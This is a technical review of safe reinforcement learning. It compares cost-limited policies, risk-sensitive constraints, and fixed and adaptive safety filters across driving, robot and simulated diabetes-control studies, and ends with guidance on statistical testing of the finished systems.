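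Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, raise the estimates mainly where the critic is uncertain. They measure how strongly each stored sample would change the critic's parameters, and treat a large effect as a sign of unfamiliarity. The upward push grows with the logarithm of this measure and doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average. Another step gives the most uncertain samples artificial cost targets, interpolated from nearby samples that the critic predicts confidently. (Interpolation could hide a small hazard if all the familiar samples around it are safe.)

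In CarGoal2, a simulated car must reach goals among hazards. The error in the slope of the learned cost map was 0.10 with this method, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for a conservative one. Compared with the ordinary critic, the method raised the reward from 7.54 to 8.84 but lowered the average cost only from 5.65 to 5.05, a difference well within the reported variation.

The cost reduction of about 40% that Bethell and colleagues report is relative to an agent with no constraint. In CarButton1, the task they cite for it, the new critic's average cost was 6.01, slightly above the ordinary critic's 5.96 and the conservative critic's 5.57, though it earned more reward than either. Its cost was also above the number listed beside the task name, presumably the limit, in four of the six tasks. Better cost estimates seem to have improved performance more than safety.

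### What an average of 25 allows

Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, limits the average cost per episode to 25. A policy with a cost of 25 in every episode meets this limit, and so does one with a cost of 0 in 99 episodes and 2,500 in the hundredth. If each episode has a 1% chance of a cost of 2,500 and otherwise has a cost of 0, there is a 37% chance that the average over 100 test episodes will be zero. Measuring the average to within 5 would take about 9,500 episodes.

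The same problem affects the multiplier during training. When each batch has 20 episodes, 82% of batches contain no disaster, and after each of those the algorithm lowers the multiplier, which reduces the penalty on risk.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires give a small example in which limiting the average leads to poor behaviour even without rare events. At each step, a machine can collect 1 unit or stop, and its total should not exceed 1. If the limit applies to the average and the policy does not track the total so far, the best policy continues with a probability of about one half at each step. The machine then collects nothing in half its runs and more than 1 unit in a quarter of them. If the policy does track the total, the machine collects 1 unit and stops.

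They therefore constrain the *excess* over a budget b:

E[ max(cost − b, 0) ] ≤ 0

For b = 25, the policy with the rare disaster has an expected excess of 24.75, and the policy that always costs 25 has none. A limit on CVaR would also distinguish them. Markov decision processes with constraints on a function of the total cost are called *utility-constrained*. Kadota, Kurano and Yasuda described them in 2006 but gave no practical way to solve them.

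### One policy for many limits

A policy trained for a limit of 25 does not take the limit as an input. The limit only influenced λ during training, so changing it afterwards does not change the machine's behavior. An operator cannot just change λ either, because many algorithms learn a single value for reward minus penalty, which is correct only for the λ used in training. A new limit then requires a new training run.

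*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is an earlier attempt to avoid this by making the policy depend on the constraint. Moghimi and Ávila Pires do so with a running balance, which starts at −b, where b is the budget, and increases with each cost. A robot with a budget of 25 that has already incurred a cost of 20 has a balance of −5, which it can use to adjust its caution to what has already happened.

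During training, each episode starts with a random budget between 0 and 30, and the algorithm keeps separate multipliers for different budgets. One critic predicts the distribution of future reward and another predicts the distribution of future cost, from which the algorithm computes the expected excess for any balance. Earlier theory used a discounted balance, which gives old costs more weight as time passes. At a discount factor of 0.99, a cost counts 7.5 times as much after 200 steps. The undiscounted sum worked much better in the experiments, though Moghimi and Ávila Pires have no theoretical explanation for this.

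They compared five versions in CarGoal1, an easier version of the car task, with a budget of 25:

| Training constrains | Budgets in training | Reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, no running balance | 25 only | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost | 25 only | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average cost | 0 to 30 | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
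| Excess cost | 25 only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Excess cost | 0 to 30 | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

All five kept the average cost below 25, but the three that constrained only the average went over budget in about a third of episodes. Constraining the excess made overruns rarer and smaller. The policy trained for many budgets still went over this budget 13 times as often as the policy trained only for a budget of 25. Moghimi and Ávila Pires prefer the flexible policy because it earns 11% more reward and its average cost is within the limit, but the single-budget policy is the better choice if every overrun is an accident.

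Across 22 Safety Gymnasium tasks, the flexible method matched or outperformed every baseline. In the six tasks with speed limits, however, the researchers picked the best budget after training, an option most baselines lack.

A version with several budgets lets an operator relax the limit on one kind of harm at a time. In CarGoal2, there were separate costs for entering hazard zones, touching vases and moving vases. Raising only the hazard budget from 0 to 25 increased the hazard cost from 2.66 to 5.89 and left the other two almost unchanged. But with all three budgets at zero, the car still had an average total cost of 4.3 per episode, so the policy doesn't reliably meet the strictest setting.

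### Multipliers and risk-sensitive constraints

The multiplier method has a problem when the constraint limits a risk measure instead of an average. Suppose the warehouse robot chooses between the loading bay and the detour by coin flip. Its average cost is exactly 25, but its entropic cost at θ = 0.1 is 33.6. To bring the entropic cost down to 25, the robot can use the bay in at most 18% of runs.

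No value of λ leads training to that policy. As the robot uses the bay more often, the entropic cost rises steeply at first and then levels off, so at any λ the penalised objective is highest either at "always the bay" or at "always the detour". This is a failure of *strong duality*. With an ordinary cost limit, all mixtures of the two routes tie at λ = 0.133, so the right mixture is one of the best policies.

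Ghosh and Moharrami (2025), in *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP*, show that the penalised problem also no longer splits into a reward minus a cost at each step, and that the best policy may depend on the history of the episode. Their remedy uses another form of the entropic measure, which for costs reads

ρ(Z) = min over τ of { τ + (E[exp(θ(Z − τ))] − 1)/θ }

For a fixed τ, the only uncertain part is the plain average of an end-of-episode penalty. Standard methods can then find the best policy if the state includes how much of τ remains. The algorithm also caps λ, because the usual argument that λ stays bounded fails without strong duality.

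Ghosh and Moharrami prove that, with high probability, the total constraint violation over K episodes grows no faster than K^(3/4). The bound on the average violation per episode therefore shrinks as K grows, but halving it takes 16 times as many episodes. The bound also contains the factor (e^(θH) − 1)/θ for an episode of H steps, which at θ = 0.1 is about 17 for ten steps and 220,000 for a hundred. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, and assumes that some policy based only on the state and the remaining budget is optimal. The bound applies to long-run learning in one environment and does not limit the cost of any particular episode.

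### From one patient to another

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests cost-limited policies in new conditions, using simulated diabetes patients. Every five minutes, a controller can recommend insulin or food. Patients differ in how quickly they absorb food and how strongly they respond to insulin, and the controller cannot observe these traits directly.

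The study covered type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 diabetes with and without a pump, in children, adolescents and adults. For each of the nine groups, the researchers trained eight safe-learning algorithms on a single virtual patient, with a cost limit of 100 per simulated day. They then ran the policies for seven days on nine other patients in the group. Their main measure was *time in range*, the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

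In the table below, the first two numeric columns show averages over all groups. The other columns show the change in percentage points when the researchers added a run-time shield.

| Algorithm | Training patients | New patients | Shield, type 1 | Shield, type 2 with pump | Shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
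| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

PCPO never learned the task. For the other seven algorithms, time in range averaged 10.4 percentage points lower on the new patients than on the training patients, which means about two and a half more hours outside the range every day. All seven met the study's example criteria of at least 80% time in range and a clinical risk index below 5 on the training patients, but none met either criterion on the new patients.

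These are clinical measures, so they don't show how far the policies exceeded the cost limit of 100. Training on one patient is also a severe test, and training on several might narrow the gap. A designer could instead train for a lower limit. If harder patients might raise the cost by 40%, the policy would need a training limit of 71, which would restrict it needlessly for patients like the one it trained on.

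#### Fixed thresholds with an adaptive predictor

The shield is a safety filter that takes the policy's most probable insulin doses, combines each with every meal size, and predicts blood glucose over the next two hours. It then lowers the probability of any action predicted to lead to a violation.

The thresholds are the same for every patient. Below 60 mg/dL, the shield calls for rescue carbohydrates and blocks insulin without using the predictor. At 80 or above, it penalises actions that would take predicted glucose below 80, which leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70. A similar threshold applies to high glucose. Only the predictor adapts to the patient, by weighting several learned glucose curves to fit the patient's recent data, and the policy needs no retraining.

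The 13 to 14% gains for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO in the paper's abstract apply only to type 2 diabetes with a pump. Averaged over the three types in the table, the gains are 8.9 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 7.8 for CPO. In a separate stress test, also with patients who followed every accepted recommendation, the average gains were 5.6 and 3.5 points.

Kwon and colleagues also tried a simpler shield that applies fixed rules to the current glucose reading. For type 1 diabetes with PPO-Lagrangian, it reduced the rate of low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5% but raised that of high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2%. Its large corrective doses could overshoot and trigger rescue meals, which sent glucose back up. With the predictive shield, the rates were 4.0% for low-glucose events and 2.4% for high-glucose events. Fixed thresholds can therefore work across many patients if the controller applies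 them to a good forecast.

Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, however, Kwon and colleagues switched off the shield's predictive check and left control to the policy, because small amounts of noise in this range made the shield over-react, for example by repeatedly recommending rescue carbohydrates. A barrier filter is strictest at the boundary, whereas this shield stops checking forecasts just before the patient's glucose reaches the limit of 70. The simulator provides some protection by rejecting all insulin doses when glucose is below 70, with or without a shield.

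The margin of 10 mg/dL is also too small for many patients. Like the earlier margins for model error, it covers overestimates of glucose only up to its own size. Kwon and colleagues set it at roughly twice the predictor's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL. On unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL in adults with type 2 diabetes who use a pump to 30 mg/dL in children with type 1, and it exceeded 10 mg/dL in five of the nine patient groups. Fitting the predictor to each patient reduced the error by only 1 to 10%.

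Some of those errors are underestimates, which do not cause low glucose, but children with type 1 diabetes would still need a much larger margin. A margin of 30 would make the shield penalise any action that took predicted glucose below 100, which is well inside the healthy range.

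## Letting the constraints change with the conditions

No single glucose margin suits all the patients in the diabetes simulations, so a designer could instead let the limit depend on the conditions. The braking car example shows how much this might improve results.

Suppose a fleet of these cars makes 1,000 emergency stops a year from 20 m/s, 100 of them on wet roads, and the filter brakes only at the boundary. If the assumed braking is fixed at 6 m/s², all 100 wet stops end in a collision. Fixing it at 3.5 m/s² prevents these collisions, but the cars then keep an extra 24 metres of distance on dry roads too. A controller that switches between the two values and identifies 99% of wet roads in time has one collision a year and keeps the extra distance only when it classifies the road as wet, a combination that no fixed value can achieve.

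The controller must detect the wet surface before the car passes the wet-road boundary. The car covers the 24 metres between that boundary and the dry-road one in 1.2 seconds. If the controller detects the wet surface only 50 metres from the obstacle, about 7 metres past the wet-road boundary, the car still hits the obstacle at 7 m/s.

### Spreading a safety budget over the remaining steps

The simplest moving limit uses only the cost so far and the current traffic. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes the *Constraint Projection Safety Shield*, which turns a cost limit for a whole episode into a limit on each action. If B is the budget for the episode,

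limit on the next action = g × (B − cost so far) / (steps left), with 0 < g ≤ 1

The context factor g falls when traffic is dense or its density is changing quickly. If the policy's action would exceed the limit, the shield replaces it with the action that has the lowest predicted risk. With a budget of 10 over 100 steps and g = 1, the limit starts at 0.1. If the car has used 8 of the budget by step 50, 2 remains for the last 50 steps, so the limit falls to 2/50 = 0.04.

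However, the car cannot have spent 8 by then if the shield is working. Each action may use at most an equal share of what is left, so at least the same share remains for every later step. As long as every action respects the limit, the limit never falls below 0.1, leaving g aside, and the car can spend at most 5 in the first 50 steps. If the total is 8, even the fallback actions must sometimes have exceeded the limit, perhaps because other vehicles had boxed the car in. Lowering the limit to 0.04 doesn't help a car that had no action within the old limit.

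When the shield does work, unused budget loosens the limit. After 90 steps with no cost, the next action may incur a cost of 1, ten times the initial limit. Caution in dense traffic has the same effect. If g = 0.5 for the first 50 steps and the car incurs the maximum allowed cost at each step, about 7.1 of the budget is left, and the limit rises to 0.14 once g returns to 1. Tomashevskiy describes the opposite pattern, in which the shield is permissive early and tightens as costs accumulate.

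The total cost still stays within the budget, because no action may cost more than what is left. This requires correct cost estimates and a fallback action that always meets the limit. (The published theorem also requires the limits themselves to add up to no more than the budget. For a car that never incurs a cost they add up to about 52, but the bound holds without that condition.)

Tomashevskiy tested the shield in highway-env, an open-source driving simulator, on four tasks with four levels of change in the traffic. The policy came from DQN, a standard algorithm that learns a value for each available action. Its average collision rate was 8.2% without the shield and 0.7% with it. The experiment didn't include a shield with a constant limit, so it doesn't show whether adapting the limit helped.

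The detailed tables also look unreliable. In the merging task, the unshielded policy's collision rates at the three levels of change are 12.31%, 19.92% and 2.54%, and its minimum distances from other vehicles are 12.31, 19.92 and 25.41. The repeated digits suggest a copying error, so the surprisingly low collision rate of 2.54% under the strongest changes is hard to trust.

### Forecasting the conditions

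A budget reflects danger only after the danger has caused some cost. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes a method intended to adjust the constraint earlier. It assumes that the driving *context* (traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise) stays fixed within each episode and changes between episodes in a pattern that a network can learn.

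One neural network infers the context from the first moments of an episode, and a second forecasts the contexts of at least the next ten episodes. Conformal prediction then uses past errors to size an ellipsoid around each forecast so that it should contain the true context with a chosen probability. A third network predicts a low quantile of the car's future *clearance*, which is the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed.

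The safety filter simulates many possible action sequences and keeps those whose predicted clearance stays above a margin even in the worst context it finds in the ellipsoid. From these, it chooses the one with the best progress and smoothness. If none qualifies, it uses a fallback action, such as braking in the current lane.

Unlike the budget shield's experiment, this one includes a fixed constraint. The table shows results for the merging task, averaged over DQN and PPO (a policy-gradient algorithm), when the context had a 30% chance of changing after each episode.

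| Safety method | Collision rate | Reward | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.52% | 10.47 | 19.36 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 | 27.52 |
| Constraint that depends on the context | 2.74% | 10.91 | 16.33 |
| Forecast without the calibrated ellipsoid | 2.03% | 10.51 | 15.75 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 | 13.78 |

The fixed constraint kept the car about twice as far from other vehicles as the full method did, but led to 32 times as many collisions and less reward. One would expect this from a limit that is too strict in some conditions and too lax in others.

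Forecasting contributed little. The large improvements came from using the context at all, which cut collisions from 6.72% to 2.74%, and from adding the ellipsoid, which cut them from 2.03% to 0.21%. If the context is constant within an episode, the controller can infer it from the first few transitions, so a forecast is useful only until then. In the published formula, the filter also checks the k-th step of the current episode against the forecast for the k-th future *episode*, and the context may have changed several times by then.

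The safety theorem bounds the chance of a violation within n steps by α + nq, where α is the chance that the context lies outside the ellipsoid and q is the quantile used for clearance. With α = 5% and q = 1%, the bound is 15% over ten steps. Adding up ten such blocks gives 150% over 100 steps, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. The theorem also assumes that both predictions are calibrated for the conditions the car is driving in, and calibration is most likely to fail in new conditions.

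These results come from a single-author preprint that used three random seeds and one simulator. Tomashevskiy asks for stronger fixed baselines and for data on how often the ellipsoids contain the true context.

The results on other road layouts need particular caution because the reported figures conflict. In the detailed merging results, the average collision rate over both algorithms and all five rates of change is 11.76% without the safety method and 0.34% with it. The summary table lists these figures for the *highway* task and gives 14.76% and 1.88% for merging. At least one row must be wrong, so it is unclear how well the method worked on the highway layout, one of the three it was not trained on.

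### When the learner cannot keep up

A learner may recognise a change and still need time to adjust its policy. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes tightening the limit when the forecast change is larger than the learner can handle. The size of the change is the distance between the current context and the one forecast ten updates ahead. The learner's capacity is a high quantile of the changes after which its violation rate in training stayed below a tolerated level for 1,000 steps. The rule is

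limit = normal limit − k × max(0, change / capacity − 1)

If the capacity is 2 and the forecast change is 3, the ratio is 1.5. With a normal limit of 0.1 and k = 0.1, the limit falls to 0.05. The limit stays at 0.1 for ratios up to 1, so it is never looser than normal.

The capacity estimate is biased upwards because it uses only the changes from which the learner recovered. If the learner recovers from half of all changes of size 3, those recoveries raise the estimate towards 3 and the failures don't lower it.

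In the merging task, the violation rate over the 1,000 steps after a change was 6.9% without protection, 5.1% with a shield that used this rule, and 4.4% when training also penalised risky actions whenever the ratio exceeded 1. The confidence intervals of the last two figures overlap, and in a later window the shield alone had a lower rate (3.1%) than the shield with the penalty (4.0%).

These numbers are weak evidence about recovery from a change, because the context had a 50% chance of switching at every step. A window of 1,000 steps after one switch contains about 500 others, though Tomashevskiy notes only that further switches may occur within it. The unprotected policy had nearly the same violation rate in the early window (6.9%) as in the late one (7.0%), so both rates probably reflect its overall average. The experiment also did not test a shield with a constant limit, and the results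 omit task reward.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) combines all three ideas and compares the result with a fixed constraint. Under strong changes, the average number of violations was 165.1 with no constraint, 4.8 with the fixed constraint and 1.6 with the adaptive ones. The corresponding rewards were 177.6, 119.5 and 109.7. The fixed constraint thus achieved 98% of the reduction in violations that the adaptive ones did. Adapting the constraint removed two thirds of the remaining violations but lowered the reward by 8%, and a slightly stricter fixed constraint might have had a similar effect. The adaptive method's detector also read the current context directly from the simulator, an advantage no real car has.

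### Filters that take the conditions as an input

Other groups have built safety filters that work across many conditions, and one has tested its filter on a real car. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) starts from *reachability analysis*, which computes, for each state, how far the car can stay from the track's edge over the next 12 seconds if it steers and brakes as well as possible against the worst disturbance. This value serves as the barrier function, and states where it is positive are recoverable.

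A safety filter normally has to be computed separately for each track and level of grip. Sahin and colleagues instead trained one neural network that takes the track boundaries ahead, the friction coefficient and the size of the disturbance as inputs. In simulation, the resulting filter kept the car within the track boundaries on 11 new layouts at every friction level tested, from 0.4 to 2.0. It intervened almost as rarely as filters built for each layout (within 1.2 percentage points), and average speeds differed by at most 0.09 m/s.

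On a full-size car, the filter then had to restrain a professional driver told to approach the boundary, and an automatic racing controller. The car's centre of gravity stayed within the boundaries in every session, at accelerations of up to about 1 g. This result does not account for the car's width.

This filter doesn't estimate friction itself. In the simulations, it receives the true value except in tests of incorrect values, and Sahin and colleagues warn that an optimistic value makes it classify too many states as recoverable. The calculation also assumes that friction stays constant over the 12 seconds it covers, so it does not directly cover a car that drives from dry asphalt onto ice. Sahin and colleagues treat the learned function as uncertified and rely on test results for evidence of safety.

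A robot can infer the missing information from its own motion. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) describe a shield for robots whose friction, mass or gravity varies between episodes in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance, and fits the weights to recent transitions by least squares. The policy takes the same weights as an input, so neither the policy nor the shield needs retraining. Conformal prediction sets the safety margin. They report a better balance of safety and reward than the baselines in simulated robot tasks, including tasks with unfamiliar parameters. As in the diabetes shield, the forecast changes while the definition of an unsafe state stays the same.

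Some shields also revise their rules as data arrive. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-learns the shield's transition probabilities during training and reports that this creates trade-offs between safety and exploration. The agent can learn that a block is mistaken only by trying the blocked action, which may be dangerous.

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses shields built from logical rules of the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system will behave as required". The method repairs the assumptions when they stop being true. In a simulated mine pump and an Atari game, agents with repaired shields obeyed the rules and earned near-optimal rewards as the environment changed.

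### A fixed filter that beat the adaptive one

The most careful comparison of fixed and adaptive filters favours the fixed ones. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car a safe distance behind the vehicle ahead. Twelve controllers drove in 2,400 simulated episodes that varied in car mass, road slope, and engine and brake response. An episode counted as safe if the gap never fell below 3 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds.

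Their adaptive filter checks each action against up to eight models of the car, each with different parameters. While the car drives, the filter drops models that fit recent data poorly and raises its margin when recent prediction errors are large.

| Filter | What changes during the drive | Safe episodes out of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter, one model | nothing | 1,785 (74.4%) |
| Eight models, small margin | nothing | 2,133 (88.9%) |
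| Adaptive filter | models and margin | 2,262 (94.3%) |
| Eight models, margin about five times as large | nothing | 2,287 (95.3%) |
| Barrier filter, eight models | nothing | 2,375 (99.0%) |

No filter allowed a collision, so the safety differences concern only the following distance. The best fixed filter's average correction was slightly smaller than the adaptive filter's, and its braking was a little smoother. On matched hardware, the adaptive filter took 21% less time per step, but it kept only 161 of 180 episodes safe, compared with 170.

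The designer had foreseen the test conditions, which helps to explain this result. The list of eight models contained every combination of mass, slope and engine response that appeared in the tests. The winning filter also had a decay rate, which makes a car slow down early, whereas the adaptive filter only required the predicted state to stay inside the margin. In a related test, a filter with all eight models but neither a margin nor a decay rate kept only 1,993 episodes safe. Comparing the winning and adaptive filters therefore does not isolate the effect of adaptation.

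Another experiment varied only how the filter set its margin. Zhou and colleagues chose a fixed margin using development data and compared it with three adaptive rules on new episodes. The fixed margin kept 162 of 180 episodes safe, and the adaptive rules kept 156, 157 and 158 safe. The difference between the fixed margin and the best adaptive rule is within sampling error, so the results show no advantage for either.

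### The case for leaving the limit alone

A fixed limit is easier to audit than one that changes with conditions. An inspector can read the number, compare it with the worst conditions the machine should handle, and test it under those conditions. If the limit depends on three features of the traffic with five levels each, it has 125 settings and 15,500 possible switches between them. A filter can be sound at every setting and still fail during a switch, as when the braking car ends up inside the wet-road boundary.

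A fixed limit also doesn't depend on a context detector. For the car, mistaking a dry road for a wet one only wastes space, but the opposite mistake can cause a collision. A detector that makes both errors equally often may have high overall accuracy and still be unacceptable.

Worse, a moving limit can loosen in the conditions that most require caution. Suppose fog hides half the surrounding vehicles from the budget shield's sensors. At first, the sudden drop in measured density counts as a change in the traffic and may lower g. But the shield detects changes by comparing the current density with a running average, which eventually falls to match the new reading. The shield then raises the limit as it would on a quiet road, although the traffic is as dense as before and the sensors detect less of it.

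Defenders of moving limits can reply that a fixed limit also assumes particular conditions. A designer who chooses b = 6 m/s² predicts a dry road for every future journey, and nothing corrects that prediction when it rains. A worst-case limit avoids this problem only if the designer knows the worst case and the machine can still do its job under that limit. The cruise-control filter met both requirements, but the worst-case wind margin stopped the drone in front of the two pillars it had to fly between.

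### Tightening and loosening

A limit that changes with conditions can keep the guarantee of a fixed one. Suppose a designer has proved that the total cost stays at or below B if no action costs more than B/T, where T is the number of steps. If the controller multiplies this limit by a factor g that never exceeds 1, every permitted action also meets the original limit, so the total still cannot exceed B. This holds for any such g, even if a faulty context detector leads the controller to choose one that makes the machine slow.

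The same argument works for barriers. Any action that satisfies

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now) + m, with m ≥ 0

also satisfies the condition without the extra margin m. What can go wrong is that no action satisfies the stricter condition. The machine then needs a fallback action that meets the *original* one, so the controller should return to the original limit when the stricter one is infeasible, and never go beyond it.

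The budget shield's context factor g can only tighten the limit on a single action, but unspent budget loosens it. A designer who wants to keep the initial per-step limit can cap the budget rule at B/T before multiplying by g. While every action meets its limit, the budget rule never falls below B/T, so the capped version behaves like a fixed limit of B/T times g. The running account of the budget then matters only after an action has exceeded its limit.

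Loosening a constraint requires a new proof because the original does not cover the additional actions. Whether a change counts as loosening depends on which setting the original proof covers. A car that switches between assumed braking of 3.5 m/s² on wet roads and 6 m/s² on dry roads behaves the same whether it is described as a dry-road controller that tightens in the wet or a wet-road controller that loosens in the dry. Without a proof about the detector, the car has only the guarantee of the loosest setting it can reach, which covers only dry roads. Tightening alone therefore adds protection but cannot recover the space that a worst-case limit wastes.

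Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference in coverage. Two of their adaptive margins could shrink when recent prediction errors were small. These margins were meant to cover 90% of errors but covered only 83.6% and 84.3%. Keeping them from falling below their initial value raised coverage to 90.4% and 90.8% but did not change the number of safe episodes.

Even a correct tightening can come too fast for the machine. If the boundary itself moves, the barrier condition must include that movement, as it does in *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025). For the warehouse robot, a boundary that advances at s metres per second changes the permitted speed towards the wall to

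u ≤ γh − s

With γ = 0.5 per second and s = 0.5 m/s, a robot 1 metre inside the boundary may stand still, and one 0.4 metres inside must retreat at 0.3 m/s. At the boundary it must retreat as fast as the boundary advances, so the boundary should never advance faster than the robot can drive. *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions* (Wiltz and Dimarogonas, 2025) derives general conditions under which a designer can add this kind of movement to an existing barrier without redesigning it.

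For the car, a safety proof that allows the constraint to loosen would need bounds on how often the detector mistakes a wet road for a dry one and how late it notices a change. Just showing with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one wet road in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent trials on wet roads without a miss.

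## Testing the finished system

A machine can complete every test run without an accident even if an assumption behind its safety guarantee is false. The table lists the main assumption behind each type of guarantee, a quantity an operator can log to check it, and the reading that should raise doubts.

| Guarantee | Main assumption | What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function with safety filter | The model is right, and every safe state has a permitted action | Steps with no permitted action; smallest h in each run, measured independently of the filter | Any step without a permitted action; measured h below zero |
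| Margin | No prediction error exceeds the assumed bound | Predicted h minus measured h after each step, divided by the margin | A value above 1 |
| Probability bound | The noise has the assumed distribution and is independent from step to step | Share of errors beyond the assumed 99th percentile; runs of errors with the same sign | A share well above 1%; long runs |
| Cost limit | Costs in use follow the same distribution as in training | The cost of every episode as well as the average | An average above the limit; more costly episodes than in training |
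| CVaR | Bad outcomes are as frequent and severe as in training | The average of the worst fraction α of measured outcomes | An average worse than the predicted CVaR |

The margin check often gives the earliest warning because it works even far from any wall. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses the term *barrier loss* for the amount by which measured h falls short of predicted h.

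The operator should also log how often the filter changes the policy's action. If the filter never intervened, a thousand runs without a violation test only the policy, so some tests need a policy designed to head for the constraint boundary. The log should also show whether each run reached its goal, because Kushwaha and Biron list deadlock as an open problem of strict barrier filters.

### How many trials a claim needs

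If a machine stays in the safe set throughout about 3,000 independent runs, that supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that it leaves the set in fewer than 0.1% of runs. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of no violation in n runs would be 0.999^n, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. More generally, n runs without a violation support a rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level.

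*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) counts a run as a failure if its smallest h is zero or less, and gives a formula that also covers tests in which some runs fail. By that formula, supporting the same claim takes about 4,740 runs if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail.

A machine with a true violation rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing the test by completing 3,000 runs without a violation. After a failure, a team may be tempted to adjust something and repeat the test until the machine passes. If the true rate is 0.1% and the adjustments don't change it, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one batch without a violation. The team should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and report every batch.

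The calculation counts runs because successive steps are not independent, so a single run of 3,000 steps on one floor is one trial. The runs must also be a random sample of the conditions in use. If 5% of journeys are on wet roads and every test was on a dry one, 3,000 clean runs are compatible with an overall failure rate of about 5.1%, because every wet journey could fail. Testing only on the training patients would likewise have missed the problem with the diabetes policies, which met their criteria only on those patients.

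### Varying the conditions

Varying friction, mass, delay and noise one at a time shows which assumption is weakest. Worsening each factor until the machine fails is more informative than recording a pass at one value. Suppose the braking car begins full braking 40 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s. It needs 33.3 metres to stop at 6 m/s², which leaves 6.7 metres in reserve. Lowering the friction step by step shows that the car hits the obstacle once its braking falls below 5 m/s². The operator can compare that limit with measurements from real roads.

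Testing faults one at a time misses combinations that use up the same safety margin. With braking reduced to 5.2 m/s², the car needs 38.5 metres to stop. With normal braking and a delay of 0.3 seconds, it needs 39.3 metres. It passes both tests, but with both faults together it needs 44.5 metres and hits the obstacle at 6.8 m/s.

Five levels of each of the four factors give 625 combinations, and testing each combination 3,000 times would take almost 1.9 million runs. A tester can instead draw all four factors at random from the conditions expected in use, which supports a claim about the overall failure rate. The tester can then try the 16 combinations of extreme values separately. The extremes are not always the worst cases, so the tester should also explore the conditions around any run in which h came close to zero.

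Some tests should exceed the design limits. Input-to-state safety gives the lowest value of h to expect in these tests, and *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) applies it to road vehicles. If the measured h falls below that value, the calculation has left something out.

Average reward is a poor summary of any of these tests. Suppose a robot earns 100 for each delivery and nothing if it crashes. If its crash rate rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, its average reward falls only from 99.9 to 99.0. Reward may even rise if the unsafe behaviour is faster.

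### Corrupted observations

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) gave cost-limited policies slightly wrong observations. In the simulated Car-Run task, a car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurs costs for crossing them or speeding. With correct observations, an ordinary policy had a reward of 561 and a cost of 0.16. With small errors chosen to do harm, its cost rose to 184 and its reward to 625. An operator who watched only the reward would have seen an improvement.

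Part of the explanation is that the best policy leaves no margin below the cost limit. If exceeding the limit would earn more reward and the policy class is rich enough, the best policy's expected cost provably equals the limit.

In the table, each cell gives the reward with correct observations, followed by the highest average cost under three types of harmful error.

| Task | No defence | Trained with random errors | Trained with errors chosen to raise cost |
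|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 184.1 | 557 / 183.9 | 506 / 0.02 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 120.7 | 698 / 81.0 | 615 / 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 89.2 | 430 / 95.2 | 270 / 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 29.0 | 729 / 28.3 | 310 / 11.2 |

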